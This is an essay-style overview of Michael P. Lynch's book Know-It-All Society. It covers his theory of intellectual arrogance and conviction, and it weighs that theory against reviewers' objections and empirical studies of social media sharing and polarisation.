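# Michael P. Lynch's Know-It-All Society: Arrogance, Tribalism and Conviction

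## The book and its account of intellectual arrogance

*Know-It-All Society: Truth and Arrogance in Political Culture* is a book by the American philosopher Michael Patrick Lynch, published by Liveright in August 2019. Lynch argues that Americans have come to treat their political views as if nobody else could improve them, that whole groups fall into this attitude, and that democracy suffers when they do. The book is just over 200 pages long and is meant for both general readers and professional philosophers. The National Council of Teachers of English gave it the 2019 George Orwell Award for honesty and clarity in public language.

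Lynch, born in 1966, teaches at the University of Connecticut and has spent much of his career on the nature of truth. He is known as a pluralist about truth, which he holds is a role that different properties can fill in different fields. A claim in physics may be true because it corresponds to the world, and a moral claim because it fits a wider body of claims. Over the past decade or so he has written more about knowledge in public life. *The Internet of Us* (2016) is about how easy access to information affects understanding. That year, according to his CV, the John Templeton Foundation put $6 million into Humility and Conviction in Public Life, a project on intellectual humility and public discourse with Lynch as principal investigator.

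*Know-It-All Society* is about how people ought to form and keep their political convictions. In a *Recently Published Book Spotlight* interview for the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Lynch traces this question to Socrates, who said that politics concerns how we ought to live. Lynch adds that how we ought to live depends in part on how we ought to believe. A democracy has two needs that are in tension: citizens must care enough to commit themselves, because an apathetic electorate is no electorate, and they must keep listening to people with other commitments.

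Dennis Gouran, a communication scholar at Pennsylvania State University, goes through the book's six chapters in a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, *Michael Patrick Lynch, Know-It-All Society* (2020). Lynch begins with the French essayist Michel de Montaigne and the psychology of overconfidence. He then discusses social media, which he calls an outrage factory, and the nature of conviction, which he ties to the kind of person one wants to be. Two chapters apply his account to American politics, one to the right and one to liberals. The last chapter proposes remedies, chiefly humility and the Socratic habit of questioning one's own beliefs.

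### What intellectual arrogance is

Lynch takes his definition of intellectual arrogance from Alessandra Tanesini, a philosopher at Cardiff University with whom he later edited two volumes on humility and arrogance. Intellectual arrogance is the attitude of people who think they have it all figured out and so need no help from anyone else's evidence or experience. Lynch's academic papers call the same idea "epistemic arrogance".

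Lynch's *Epistemic Arrogance and the Value of Political Dissent*, a chapter in a 2018 collection, gives the most detailed version, built on three characters. The Dogmatic Listener is a colleague who never interrupts and replies politely, but is only waiting his turn to speak. He never changes his mind or admits he might need another perspective. The Blamer is an aunt with biases about race and class. She changes her views when someone shows her a mistake, but always blames whoever misinformed her. The Mansplainer comes to accept your argument, restates it in his own terms and insists he has discovered the real flaw in his earlier position.

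The Blamer and the Mansplainer both change their minds, which is why Lynch does not equate arrogance with refusing to budge. They go wrong over credit and blame: she will not own her errors, and he will not admit that he learned anything from you. (The Blamer in fact fits the definition rather badly, since she does accept correction from other people. Lynch offers it only as a rough description.)

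Lynch also insists that arrogance is an attitude and not a trait. Traits are stable, but a person can be arrogant about politics and modest about cooking, or arrogant this year and less so the next. The attitude also always involves other people. Nobody could adopt it alone on an island, because it is about how a person ranks their own outlook against what others might contribute. Lynch compares it to contempt. Someone contemptuous of religion thinks religious beliefs are false and also looks down on the people who hold them.

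This account separates arrogance from confidence. Lynch imagines a black woman who accurately describes the racism she meets, though white people keep telling her she exaggerates it. He says she does well to stick to her convictions, and to say so publicly, because her experience has given her information that others lack.

Lynch also distinguishes arrogance from overconfidence and from error, and here he relies most on Tanesini. In *Arrogance and the Space of Reasons* (2018), a short essay for Cardiff University's blog, Lynch grants that arrogant people almost always overestimate how likely they are to be right. But their distinctive mistake is about why they are right. They think their view is superior "because it reflects their self-esteem", and whether it reflects the world no longer matters to them. An arrogant person can therefore be correct. Suppose someone accepts that vaccines are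 safe because that is what clever people like himself believe, and would accept it whatever the trials had shown. His belief is true, and he may even hold it with the right degree of confidence, but on Lynch's account his relation to the truth is still distorted.

Lynch says that the arrogant confuse ego with truth. Self-confidence ordinarily follows from having got things right, but the arrogant treat it as an end in itself and substitute it for getting things right. Because they also hide this substitution from themselves, Lynch calls arrogance a kind of bad faith and expects the arrogant to deny it. In a paper on intellectual self-trust, Tanesini makes the related point that trusting one's own mind appropriately depends on attitudes to the self that are not defensive.

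*Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded* (2025), by the Notre Dame philosopher Laura Frances Callahan, bears on this definition because it argues against the common assumption that arrogance is simply being too sure and too hard to move. Callahan finds that assumption in the philosophy of disagreement and in the questionnaires psychologists use to measure humility, most of whose items ask whether people are willing to revise their opinions. Her counterexamples are stubborn people who are not arrogant. Jim believes that a roulette wheel must come up black because it has not done so for a long time, and he cannot follow the explanation of why this is a fallacy. He is confused, perhaps drunk, and may still be very humble. Someone slow to believe that a friend steals tomatoes from the grocery store is partial to the friend. A religious believer who shrugs off routine challenges may simply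 have settled the question and see no reason to reopen it. For Callahan, people are arrogant when attention to their own ego distracts them from the evidence.

That is close to what Lynch says about self-esteem, so Callahan's argument supports that half of his account, but it raises a problem for the other half. Suppose a believer holds that no neighbour could improve her creed because it came from God. She is arrogant by the short definition but may not be by the self-esteem test, since her certainty does not rest on a high opinion of herself. A Christian reader raised nearly this case in the comments under the Cardiff University essay, asking whether it could be arrogance to follow a word that was not his own. Lynch needs the self-esteem clause to answer him, but that clause describes a motive that, by Lynch's own account, people are rarely conscious of. Denying the motive therefore doesn't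 show whether someone has it. Anyone who wants to call an opponent arrogant has to look at conduct, at how the person handles credit and blame, and the three characters are more useful for that than the definition is.

### From one person to a tribe

Montaigne lived through the French wars of religion in the sixteenth century and blamed much of the cruelty around him on people's certainty. Peggy Kurkowski, in Open Letters Review's *Know-It-All Society by Michael Patrick Lynch*, quotes his view that the plague on mankind is "the opinion that he knows something." Montaigne responded by retiring to a tower to write. Lynch accepts his warning but thinks retreat is an ineffective answer for people living in societies as destructive as modern ones can be.

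Lynch holds that overrating one's knowledge is part of human nature, and he surveys experiments to show it. In a Goodreads review of the book, Ryan Boissonneault picks out two of the findings. One is the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in a field to overrate themselves in it. The other is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how a familiar thing works until somebody asks them to explain it. In the chapter on dissent, Lynch discusses experiments that Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published in 2015. People who had looked up explanations on the internet rated their own knowledge more highly afterwards, even on topics unrelated to the search and when the experimenters controlled for content and time. The three psychologists concluded that people mistake information they can access for knowledge "in the head".

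The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, describes a survey of attitudes to genetically modified food. Among scientists, 88% called such food safe, compared with 37% of laypeople. The researchers asked participants how strongly they opposed it and how well they understood the issues, then tested their general knowledge of science. The most extreme opponents knew the least, though they rated their own understanding highest. David Dunning, one of the two psychologists the Dunning-Kruger effect is named after, gives another example in Pacific Standard's *We Are All Confident Idiots*. People who claim political expertise will say they know of the fictitious Michael Merrington as well as Susan Rice, then the national security adviser.

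These results show that people overrate what they know but, by Lynch's own distinction, not yet that they are arrogant. In the studies of explanatory depth, people who try and fail to explain a device tend to lower their estimate of their understanding, as someone open to improvement would. Overconfidence makes it easier to feel no need of other people, but something else must sustain that feeling once the evidence turns against it. Lynch's answer is self-esteem, and in politics much of a person's self-esteem comes from the groups he belongs to.

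Intellectual arrogance becomes tribal when people think "we know, and they do not." In the Cardiff University essay, Lynch says this attitude comes from identifying with one group and is directed at another. His example is white people who feel that white culture is superior and so treat minorities' reports of injustice as not even worth refuting. In such cases, one group has usually ruled out another as a source of knowledge on a whole range of subjects, not just a single belief, before anyone has spoken.

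Tribal arrogance, the view that outsiders have nothing to teach, often occurs together with tribal epistemology, which means judging a claim by whether it serves one's group and ignoring the evidence for it. They are different, because a group could apply this bad test to claims while thinking rather poorly of itself. Lynch told the Blog of the APA that "fake news" has become a label for news one doesn't like, which is an example of tribal epistemology. Using the label becomes arrogant when people use it to dismiss whoever reported the news.

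Lynch's main explanation for why groups become arrogant is status threat, the perception that one's group is losing its place. In UConn Today's *Know-It-All Society*, an interview from the month of publication, he says that social and demographic change leads many white Americans to feel they are losing power. Tribal arrogance then reassures them: "It makes you feel powerful again." Authoritarian leaders can feed this insecurity by inventing threats, which keeps up the demand for reassurance. The explanation is a causal claim about millions of voters, and it needs evidence that an analysis of the word "arrogance" cannot supply. But it fits that analysis, because people who rely on a belief for their self-esteem will cling to it most tightly when that self-esteem is under attack.

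Lynch's progression ends in a politics of "us over them", which he distinguishes from mere "us vs. them", where rival groups can oppose each other as equals. Once one group thinks that it alone knows, its members see no need to answer to the others. Lynch thinks that past a certain point this leads to dehumanisation, the condition Montaigne feared.

Lynch makes the academic version of the argument in *Arrogance, Truth and Public Discourse* (2018), a paper in the journal *Episteme*. He starts from an ideal he shares with the American philosopher John Dewey, that democracy should be a "space of reasons" in which citizens give one another reasons they can recognise as reasons. He offers four arguments that arrogance undermines this ideal, especially when powerful people are arrogant. The Cardiff University essay from the same year describes the damage more plainly. Arrogant citizens avoid discussion,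 both because they expect to learn nothing and because it might make the less committed on their own side waver. They do not consider themselves accountable to the people they look down on, and so deny them the basic respect owed to anyone who thinks and acts. Those people may then give up on public debate or begin to doubt their own standing as knowers. Lynch adds that group arrogance is wrong regardless of its consequences, because it denies the equal respect on which democracy rests.

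### The right and the liberals

Lynch opens the chapter on the American right with Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany and wrote about how the Nazis won followers. According to Gouran, Lynch takes from her the pairing of "perceived superiority and defensive insecurity". Hitler cultivated both by telling his followers that they were superior to others and that those others threatened them. The two attitudes grew into an ideology that combined arrogance with resentment and hatred.

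Lynch's account of arrogance explains how people can be sure of their superiority and still be afraid, though the two seem contradictory. People who believe something because it is their own view, or their group's, stake their self-esteem on it, so losing an argument threatens them more than it threatens people whose confidence rests on achievement. Lynch sees striking parallels in the behaviour of Donald Trump and those around him. He calls Trump "exhibit number 1" to UConn Today and cites "I alone can fix it" as a boast that appeals to people who feel threatened.

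Lynch begins his chapter on liberals with the common complaint that they are smug. Some people blame the smugness on identity politics, the practice of organising politically around a shared identity such as race, gender or sexuality, and Lynch spends much of the chapter defending it against them. He distinguishes two things called identity politics. In one, members of a marginalised group ask others to recognise them and their experiences. In the other, a group simply pursues its own advantage against everyone else. Lynch thinks that critics of the left, including the liberal historian of ideas Mark Lilla, conflate the two.

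Lynch instead faults liberals for mistaking their commitment to truth for "a commitment to one's own superiority". Liberals have traditionally believed that people can discover the truth, and they are proud of believing it, so they can easily come to suppose that their own side has it. The result is contempt, which, according to Gouran, Lynch calls arrogance's twin. Anger can pass or meet with an apology, but contempt is harder to retreat from because it dismisses the other person. In Lynch's view, it also hurt liberals politically, since people who do not take their opponents seriously are slow to notice when those opponents are winning. His example is the 2016 election.

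### The dispute over even-handedness

Some readers think the book is biased against the right, though professional reviewers mostly have not. An anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews writes that Lynch "remains objective" about both sides. Kurkowski, in Open Letters Review, says that no one escapes the book's criticism, but she also treats Trump as the worst example of the incivility it deplores, so she may not have been looking for bias against the right. The complaint comes from members of the public, two of whom argue it at length.

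In a StoryGraph review posted as peterseanesq, Peter Bradley, who writes from the right, accuses Lynch of stacking the deck "like a crooked cardsharp" in *Know-It-All Society*. He says Lynch discusses conservatives by way of Arendt and the Nazis but gives a sympathetic account of how others have misunderstood liberals. Bradley weakens his case when he ridicules Lynch for mentioning neo-Nazi marches on college campuses and says they do not happen. The chant "Jews will not replace us", which he quotes later in the same review, comes from the torchlit march through the University of Virginia in August 2017.

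A Goodreads reviewer named Josh is harder to dismiss, because he agrees with most of the book's diagnosis and with its call for humility. He accepts the distinction between the two kinds of identity politics but objects that Lynch always attributes the tribal kind to the right and the kind that seeks recognition to the left. He also says that nearly all the examples from the right are extremists. He wants Lynch to engage with serious critics of the left, such as those who question Black Lives Matter's claims about police shootings, and he calls the comparison with the fascism of the 1930s and 1940s laughably simplistic.

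Lynch has not answered these readers, but his published remarks suggest what he would say. He told the Blog of the APA that each side describes the other as arrogant know-it-alls and that "maybe both sides have a point". The vice can be common to both sides without being equally dangerous on both, and he told UConn Today that arrogance is "an affliction of the powerful—or those that want to be". Given an opening in the same interview to blame the civil rights movements for hardening political divisions, Lynch replied that they had done a great deal to cure arrogance, since many people who once "knew" that being gay was a moral failing now see that as a mistake. His defence of identity politics follows from this. If arrogance is the refusal to learn from other people's experience, then a movement that brings unheard experience into public view works against arrogance, and an author who treats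 that movement like a party of racial supremacy has misapplied the theory.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects equal blame by default, but it is a weaker answer to Josh's complaint about examples. Comparing marching neo-Nazis with condescending professors sets the worst of one side against ordinary members of the other, and a reader learns little from it about the arrogance of ordinary conservatives. The appeal to power also does not always favour the left. Lynch concedes that liberals dominate university faculties and are tempted to think conservatives cannot measure up as scholars. By his own principle, any arrogance they show there is the arrogance of the powerful. Yet in a note that Bradley quotes, he calls "viewpoint diversity" a term "I don't really understand" and dismisses affirmative action for conservative academics as unserious. He argues that such a policy might be unconstitutional,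 that liberal professors would have to judge who counts as conservative, and that conservatives mostly oppose it. These are reasons against one remedy, and he does not look for another. He works in such a faculty himself, and by his own theory that is where he had most reason to ask what he might be failing to hear.

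## How beliefs become convictions and what social media does to them

Lynch used to think Americans were polarised because many of them reasoned badly or did not value science. He told UConn Today that he changed his mind when he looked at how people form their convictions. Their attitudes towards evidence and each other seemed to matter more than their skill at reasoning. Lynch therefore needs an account of what a conviction is, a question he thinks philosophers have oddly neglected.

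### Conviction and the kind of person one wants to be

Lynch defines a conviction as "a commitment that reflects the kind of person we want to be", in a line from the book that Gouran quotes. A belief that doesn't reflect this, such as the belief that two and two make four, is not a conviction, however firmly someone holds it. Lynch is as sure of that sum as he is of anything, and just as sure that he exists, but he told the Blog of the APA that it would be odd to call either belief a conviction.

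Lynch calls this identity aspirational because people often fall short of it. A woman who wants to be a good steward of her land may be convinced that pesticides are wrong and still use them in a bad year. His own examples are mostly religious convictions and views on abortion, the death penalty or gun control, though he thinks almost any opinion can become a conviction. In *‘Always Sticking to Your Convictions’ Sounds Like a Good Thing*, a September 2019 op-ed in UConn Today, he mentions a Twitter quarrel about which fried chicken sandwich was best.

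Evidence against a conviction feels like an attack because the conviction is part of how a person sees himself. A man who learns that he has the wrong time for a train is annoyed and checks the timetable. But if he supports the death penalty because he sees himself as someone who stands up for victims, a good argument against it means he may have been wrong about himself too. Lynch says that giving up a conviction, or even admitting that it needs work, feels like self-betrayal. It also feels like betraying the tribe, because people build their political identities from stories that their groups tell.

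Those stories tend to start with whom to vote for and spread to cars, sports and coffee, and eventually to questions that data ought to settle. Lynch's main example is the denial of climate change. How much the planet has warmed, and why, are questions of fact. But once denial has become part of who "we" are, he told UConn Today, "the evidence, pro or con, becomes irrelevant", even if the denier insists otherwise. Lynch thinks treating evidence as irrelevant is a surer sign of trouble than holding a belief firmly. Most moral and religious convictions are easy to protect from hard evidence because there is little of it, but there is plenty on the climate.

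Lynch also lists immigration and impeachment, but they fit less well. Evidence can show whether a border wall reduces illegal crossings, but not how many immigrants a country should admit. A voter who treats that second question as a matter of conviction has not misunderstood what kind of question it is.

### When it pays to ignore the evidence

Lynch says convictions can make it "practically rational for us to be epistemically irrational". A belief is practically rational if holding it serves a person's interests, and epistemically rational if the person came to it in a way that tends to lead to the truth. He credits Dan Kahan of Yale and his colleagues with emphasising that a belief can be rational in one sense but not the other.

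Suppose a voter, Dana, lives in a town where nearly everyone thinks climate change is a hoax. Good climate policy would be worth $100,000 to her over her lifetime, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether the country gets it. The expected value to her of voting on the truth is then one cent. Suppose also that she values her friendships at $20,000 and that siding with the scientists carries a 5% risk of losing them. That is an expected cost of $1,000, or 100,000 times the gain, so she does best to agree with her friends whether or not climate change is real. If a hundred million voters are in her position and each makes the same sensible choice, they all lose the policy.

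The numbers only give Dana a reason to keep quiet, since she could believe the scientists, nod along at the barbecue and lose no friends. To explain why she would come to share her friends' belief, Lynch needs the aspirational self, the person she wants to be. If Dana wants to be a loyal and plain-spoken member of her community, she falls short of that by secretly disagreeing with it, even if no one finds out. She can't simply decide to believe what her friends believe, so her interests have to shape her beliefs indirectly, by influencing what she reads and how hard she looks for flaws in it.

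Some philosophers doubt that people like Dana are irrational in any sense. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst accepts most of the usual psychological explanation of why people predictably polarise but denies that they are wrong to do so. In *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers*, Begby argues that polarisation within or between groups need not involve irrational individuals. If Dana has never met a climate scientist, and her neighbours have proved reliable about everything else, their word is evidence for her.

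Lynch (2026), in *Political Narratives and Concrete Democratic Hope*, replies to a similar argument by the philosopher Manuel Almagro. He grants that two people with different experiences can be equally justified, from their own points of view, in believing opposite things. But he says we can also ask whose beliefs come from reliable methods, and climate deniers do badly by that standard. This is a fair reply, though it considerably softens the charge of irrationality, since Dana may be doing the best she can with what she has. Lynch seems content with that. He would blame a health secretary who ignores science more than an ordinary voter who does the same, and in most cases he cares less about the individual than about whether a society's schools, courts and universities protect reliable ways of finding things out.

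Lynch thinks conviction and arrogance (the attitude that other people cannot improve one's view) strengthen each other, in what Gouran calls a "conviction/arrogance spiral". Once a belief is part of someone's self-image, criticism of it hurts, and the easiest way to protect oneself is to decide that the critics have nothing to teach. People who dismiss their critics are corrected less often and feel more certain of the belief. They then stake more self-esteem on it, so the next criticism hurts more. The account is plausible, but confirming it would take a study that followed the same people for years.

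### Google-knowing and the outrage factory

According to Lynch, the internet helps turn beliefs into convictions by supplying support for what people already think and rewarding them for showing how strongly they feel about it.

He calls the first "Google-knowing". People use a search engine to pick up information, and often to confirm what they already believe, without thinking much about whether the results are any good. They come away feeling better informed than they are, as people did in Matthew Fisher's experiments after looking things up. In a 2018 lecture at Oxford, Lynch added that the quantity of claims online can make even careful people closed-minded. It used to be reasonable to dismiss a wild story because a credible source would have reported it if it were true. Now almost everyone has already come across the wild story somewhere. Nobody has time to check all such stories, so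 people return to the few sites they trust and dismiss the rest. Each of them has a decent reason for doing this, but they end up considering fewer alternatives to their own views.

The second part of his account is expressivism about sharing. In the mid-twentieth century, some philosophers argued that people who call an act wrong are expressing a feeling about it, even if they think they are stating a fact. Lynch does not accept this about moral language in general, but he thinks something like it is true of sharing news online. Sharing a story looks like vouching for it, which is why people write on their profiles that retweets are not endorsements. Yet Lynch argues that people often share stories they have not read, and that they share most the stories that stir strong feeling. He concludes that the main function of sharing is to express emotion, and in politics mostly outrage.

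Lynch takes the idea of a main, or "stabilizing", function from Ruth Millikan, a philosopher and colleague at Connecticut. The stabilizing function of a kind of communication is whatever explains why people keep doing it. *Do we really understand how 'fake news' works?* (Lynch, 2019) gives the example of basketball fans who yell "Air ball!" at a player taking a free throw. Fans keep yelling it because it distracts the player, though someone new to the game might think they were predicting a miss. Lynch thinks social media users make a similar mistake about their own behaviour. They keep sharing because other people reward displays of tribal feeling with likes and shares, but they believe they are passing on knowledge. Lynch calls this "semantic blindness" in the abstract of his Oxford lecture, and thinks propagandists exploit it.

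In *I. Am. Outraged*, an excerpt from the book, Lynch calls social media an "outrage factory" and compares it to a boot camp for convictions, which builds trust among the recruits and teaches them to loathe the enemy. The companies profit because strong feeling holds attention. He thinks changing the reaction buttons would not help much. He imagines Facebook replacing its emoticons with "justified by the evidence", "not justified by the evidence" and "need more information". People might be more thoughtful for a while, but he expects that they would soon press "justified by the evidence" to mean "hooray".

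The comparison with basketball has a weakness. "Air ball!" distracts the player whether or not the ball misses, but a story about a politician's crime enrages only people who think the crime happened, or at least might have, so the outrage depends on readers taking the post as a report. Lynch allows that one act can do several things, and that people may well be asserting the headline, which they usually have read. Given that, it is hard to see why expressing emotion should be the primary function and informing people a secondary one, since the first depends on the second.

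### Pizzagate

In 2016 a story spread online that Hillary Clinton and other Democrats were running a child sex-trafficking ring from the basement of Comet Ping Pong, a pizzeria in Washington. Alex Jones of the conspiracy site Infowars discussed it at length. Strangers sent death threats to the owners and to other restaurants on the block. One or two people at a time stood outside with signs.

Edgar Maddison Welch heard the story from friends in North Carolina. According to Lynch's Oxford lecture, Welch had only just got an internet connection and used it to visit the sites his friends recommended, which confirmed what they had told him. That December he drove to Washington. *Flight from reason* (Patterson, 2020) describes how Welch told the customers to flee, searched the restaurant and opened fire with an assault rifle. The door he expected to lead to the basement opened onto a closet, and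 the building had no basement. He put down the gun and came out.

Lynch points out that Welch was being open-minded, in a way. He heard something strange and researched it, and Google-knowing gave him false confidence in it. But Lynch is more interested in the many other people who said they believed that children were captive at a particular address. Hardly any of them did what such a belief would seem to demand. Some of the story's loudest promoters had been saying that somebody had to do something, but after the attack they denied that anyone like them would, and claimed that Welch was an actor hired by the conspirators. Lynch sees self-deception here. If most of them were really expressing their hatred of Clinton, their staying at home is no surprise, and Welch's mistake was to treat the story as information.

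But staying at home is weak evidence of disbelief. Plenty of people sincerely believe that a local factory is poisoning the river and do nothing about it. Anyone who thought Clinton's friends controlled the police also had a reason not to call the police. And sending a death threat, though vile, is a way of taking action.

### What the studies of sharing measured

Lynch writes that people do not read at least 60% of the news stories they share. The figure goes back to Maksym Gabielkov and colleagues (2016), who matched a month of Twitter posts containing shortened links to news sites with the clicks on those links. They found that 59% of the links got no clicks, but this does not measure how many people read what they share. Someone may read an article on the newspaper's own site and then post a link that nobody follows, while someone else may post a link without opening the article and get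 a thousand clicks. In the lecture Lynch also mentions a social media executive who told a private meeting that up to 90% of users shared without reading, but he admits that he cannot verify it.

Lynch was probably right about people sharing links they haven't read, though the study he relied on did not establish it. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2024) later analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links and found that people had shared about three-quarters of the links without clicking on them.

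His other statistic is that every moral sentiment in a tweet raises its chance of being shared by 20%. It comes from William Brady and colleagues (2017), who collected over 560,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional went with about 20% more retweets. The effect was stronger among people on the same political side, which fits Lynch's point about tribes. But the study was observational, so part of the difference may come from who writes such tweets and when. The effect also varies. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people framed an issue around individuals. On questions of governance the effect weakened, and it could reverse once the researchers accounted for very active users.

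Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2021) argue instead that people share falsehoods because they aren't thinking about accuracy at the time. They showed Americans true and false headlines, asking some whether each was accurate and others whether they would share it. People were far better at separating true from false when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. In another experiment, the researchers messaged more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links from the right-wing sites Breitbart or Infowars, asking them to judge the accuracy of a single headline. The users then shared news from somewhat better sources. Of the false headlines people were willing to share, the team estimated that about half were due to inattention and only about a sixth to people knowingly sharing falsehoods.

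These results don't refute expressivism. Lynch is explaining what keeps people sharing, and he never says that they knowingly prefer falsehoods. Likes and outrage may distract them from accuracy. The two accounts do differ on what a reminder can achieve. Pennycook's users behaved as if they cared about accuracy once somebody brought it up, while Lynch expects people to use evidence buttons to cheer for their side. Both could be right, since a single message may work even if a permanent button loses its effect, and a platform could test this by running the buttons for a year. Lynch's own advice to ask whether there is evidence for a story before sharing it makes sense only if Pennycook is at least partly right.

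### Whether feeds make people hostile

The claim that platforms make people hostile goes further than the claim that people share outrage, and researchers have tested it in large experiments. Most of these measure affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. A common tool is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

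The best-known results, published in 2023, went against Lynch. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual one ranked by an algorithm. Other experiments limited reshared posts or showed users less from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. People with the chronological feed saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their attitudes did not change.

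Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinion to the right. They were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is partly because people had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and kept following them afterwards. A null result from switching an algorithm off, like Meta's, therefore cannot show that the algorithm never had an influence. But hostility between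 the parties did not change in either direction, so this experiment also fails to support Lynch's claim about hostility.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hostile posts specifically, which none of those experiments did. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds during the 2024 campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. The details are in an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The 1,256 participants used their normal feed for three days. For the next week, some saw fewer of these posts and others saw more, while control groups kept the ordinary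 feed. Seeing fewer made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The anger people reported while scrolling fell by about five points out of 100 when they saw fewer of the posts and rose by about five when they saw more, but the survey afterwards found no effect on emotions.

This is the best evidence for the outrage factory, because when the researchers changed how much outrage people saw, hostility changed with it. It gives less support to Lynch's explanation of why platforms spread outrage. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted content, or in how long they stayed. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that holds generally, platforms may be spreading outrage as a by-product of promoting politics.

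A week is also a short time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar experiment for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. It tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another that added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap on the thermometer by about 1.5 degrees. American polarisation has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this undoes roughly two and a half years of growth. Participants felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. They spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, which suggests that a calmer feed does not always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

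Redesigning a whole platform could have a larger effect. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and politicians and journalists had no reason to change what they posted for a few thousand volunteers. Stray and colleagues think that they might if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, since other researchers have seen people adapt their posts to algorithms, but the experiment could not measure this. Lynch cares most about whether people think the other party has something to teach, and they can feel warmer towards it without thinking so. The survey's questions on empathy between the parties come closer to measuring this, and the new rankings made no significant difference to the answers.

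## Combining humility with conviction, and what reviewers thought of it

Lynch thinks a democracy needs citizens who are humble without giving up their convictions, but his own account of conviction makes this difficult. If a conviction reflects the person one wants to be, evidence against it hurts. Humility seems to require keeping beliefs separate enough from the self that such evidence doesn't hurt. *Intellectual humility* (2019), a post on Cardiff University's blog, describes humble people as keeping a healthy independence between intellect and ego, so that being wrong does not threaten their sense of worth.

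### What Lynch means by humility

In Big Questions Online's *Does Intellectual Humility Matter for Democracy?*, Lynch describes intellectually humble people as those who think other people's evidence and experience could improve their view of the world. Revising one's opinions alone is not enough, and neither is being cautious or sceptical. Someone who says that nobody can really know whether vaccines work is full of doubt but isn't trying to learn from anyone. Lynch's humble person listens because they want to know things. Lynch also thinks humility matters morally, because it is hard to respect fellow citizens as people who can judge for themselves while assuming that one has nothing to learn from them.

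Many philosophers define intellectual humility differently. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define it as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. People who own a limitation believe they have it, admit it, care about it, and regret it without becoming hostile. One of their examples is an associate dean who knows he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically, and then blames his staff or the recession. He is aware of his limitation but doesn't own it. In another example, a woman called Mary owns hers. When someone mentions an author as if everybody had read him, she says she has never heard of him.

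A person could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A castaway, for example, could own his bad memory for tides with nobody there to learn from. Whitcomb and his co-authors also treat considering other people's perspectives as a separate virtue, open-mindedness, which a person could have without humility. Lynch's definition sounds more like open-mindedness, though he seems to want both, since Kurkowski quotes him in Open Letters Review as asking readers to "own our limitations". Some critics think the limitations-owning account neglects how humble people treat others. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, replies that some of this good conduct comes from other virtues, and that owning one's limitations already involves other people. Lynch has good reason to combine the two ideas, because someone who listens to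 everybody but can't admit a mistake is no better than the Mansplainer.

Neither definition makes humility a kind of meekness. Whitcomb and colleagues place it between arrogance and servility, in which people see little in themselves except their limitations. Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018), in *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, built a questionnaire on this idea and found that people who scored as humbler also tended to be more assertive. Humility also doesn't require people to compromise whenever they disagree. A nurse who has measured a dose has no reason to give the patient the average of her figure and a visitor's guess.

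### How the two can fit together

Lynch makes his case for compatibility in several places: his op-ed on sticking to one's convictions, a chapter in Finger and Wagner's *Bias, Belief, and Conviction in an Age of Fake Facts* (2023), and passages from the book and from his 2020 chapter "Conviction and Humility", which Hannon and Kidd (2024), in *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?*, quote. The argument runs roughly like this:

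1. Democracy needs people with convictions, because apathetic voters are ineffective ones.
2. Someone with a conviction is willing to act on it, reason from it and defend it against objections, and it reflects who they want to be.
3. Being committed is not the same as being certain. In a crisis, people sometimes have to commit themselves to a plan before the evidence is in.
4. Humility is an attitude to how one's views might improve. I can think that you could improve my view without thinking that it is false.
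5. A person can therefore act on a view, and argue for it, while staying ready to learn from others about it.
6. Humility itself takes confidence, since insecure people find it hardest to admit a mistake.

Lynch's best resource for the remaining problem about the self is the word "aspirational". A woman who wants to be a good mother may not know exactly what that takes, so when a doctor tells her she has been putting the baby to sleep in an unsafe position, the correction brings her closer to what she wants to be. It threatens her only if she thinks she is already a good mother. But this works only for some aspirations. If a man wants to be a loyal member of his group, and loyalty means agreeing with it, then learning that the group is wrong takes him further from what he wants to be.

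Maria, for example, wants to be someone who stands up for low-paid workers. She campaigns to raise her town's minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour and believes that no worker will lose by it. A café owner tells her that when a neighbouring town did the same, cafés cut hours. Someone who works 30 hours a week at $16 earns $480, and would need 24 hours at $20 to earn the same. Maria checks and finds that most workers in the other town dropped to about 27 hours and earned $540, but those in small cafés dropped to 22 and earned $440. She gives up her belief that nobody loses but keeps her conviction, which is why she now wants a slower increase for small employers and help for workers who lose hours. This isn't a compromise with the café owner, who wanted no increase at all.

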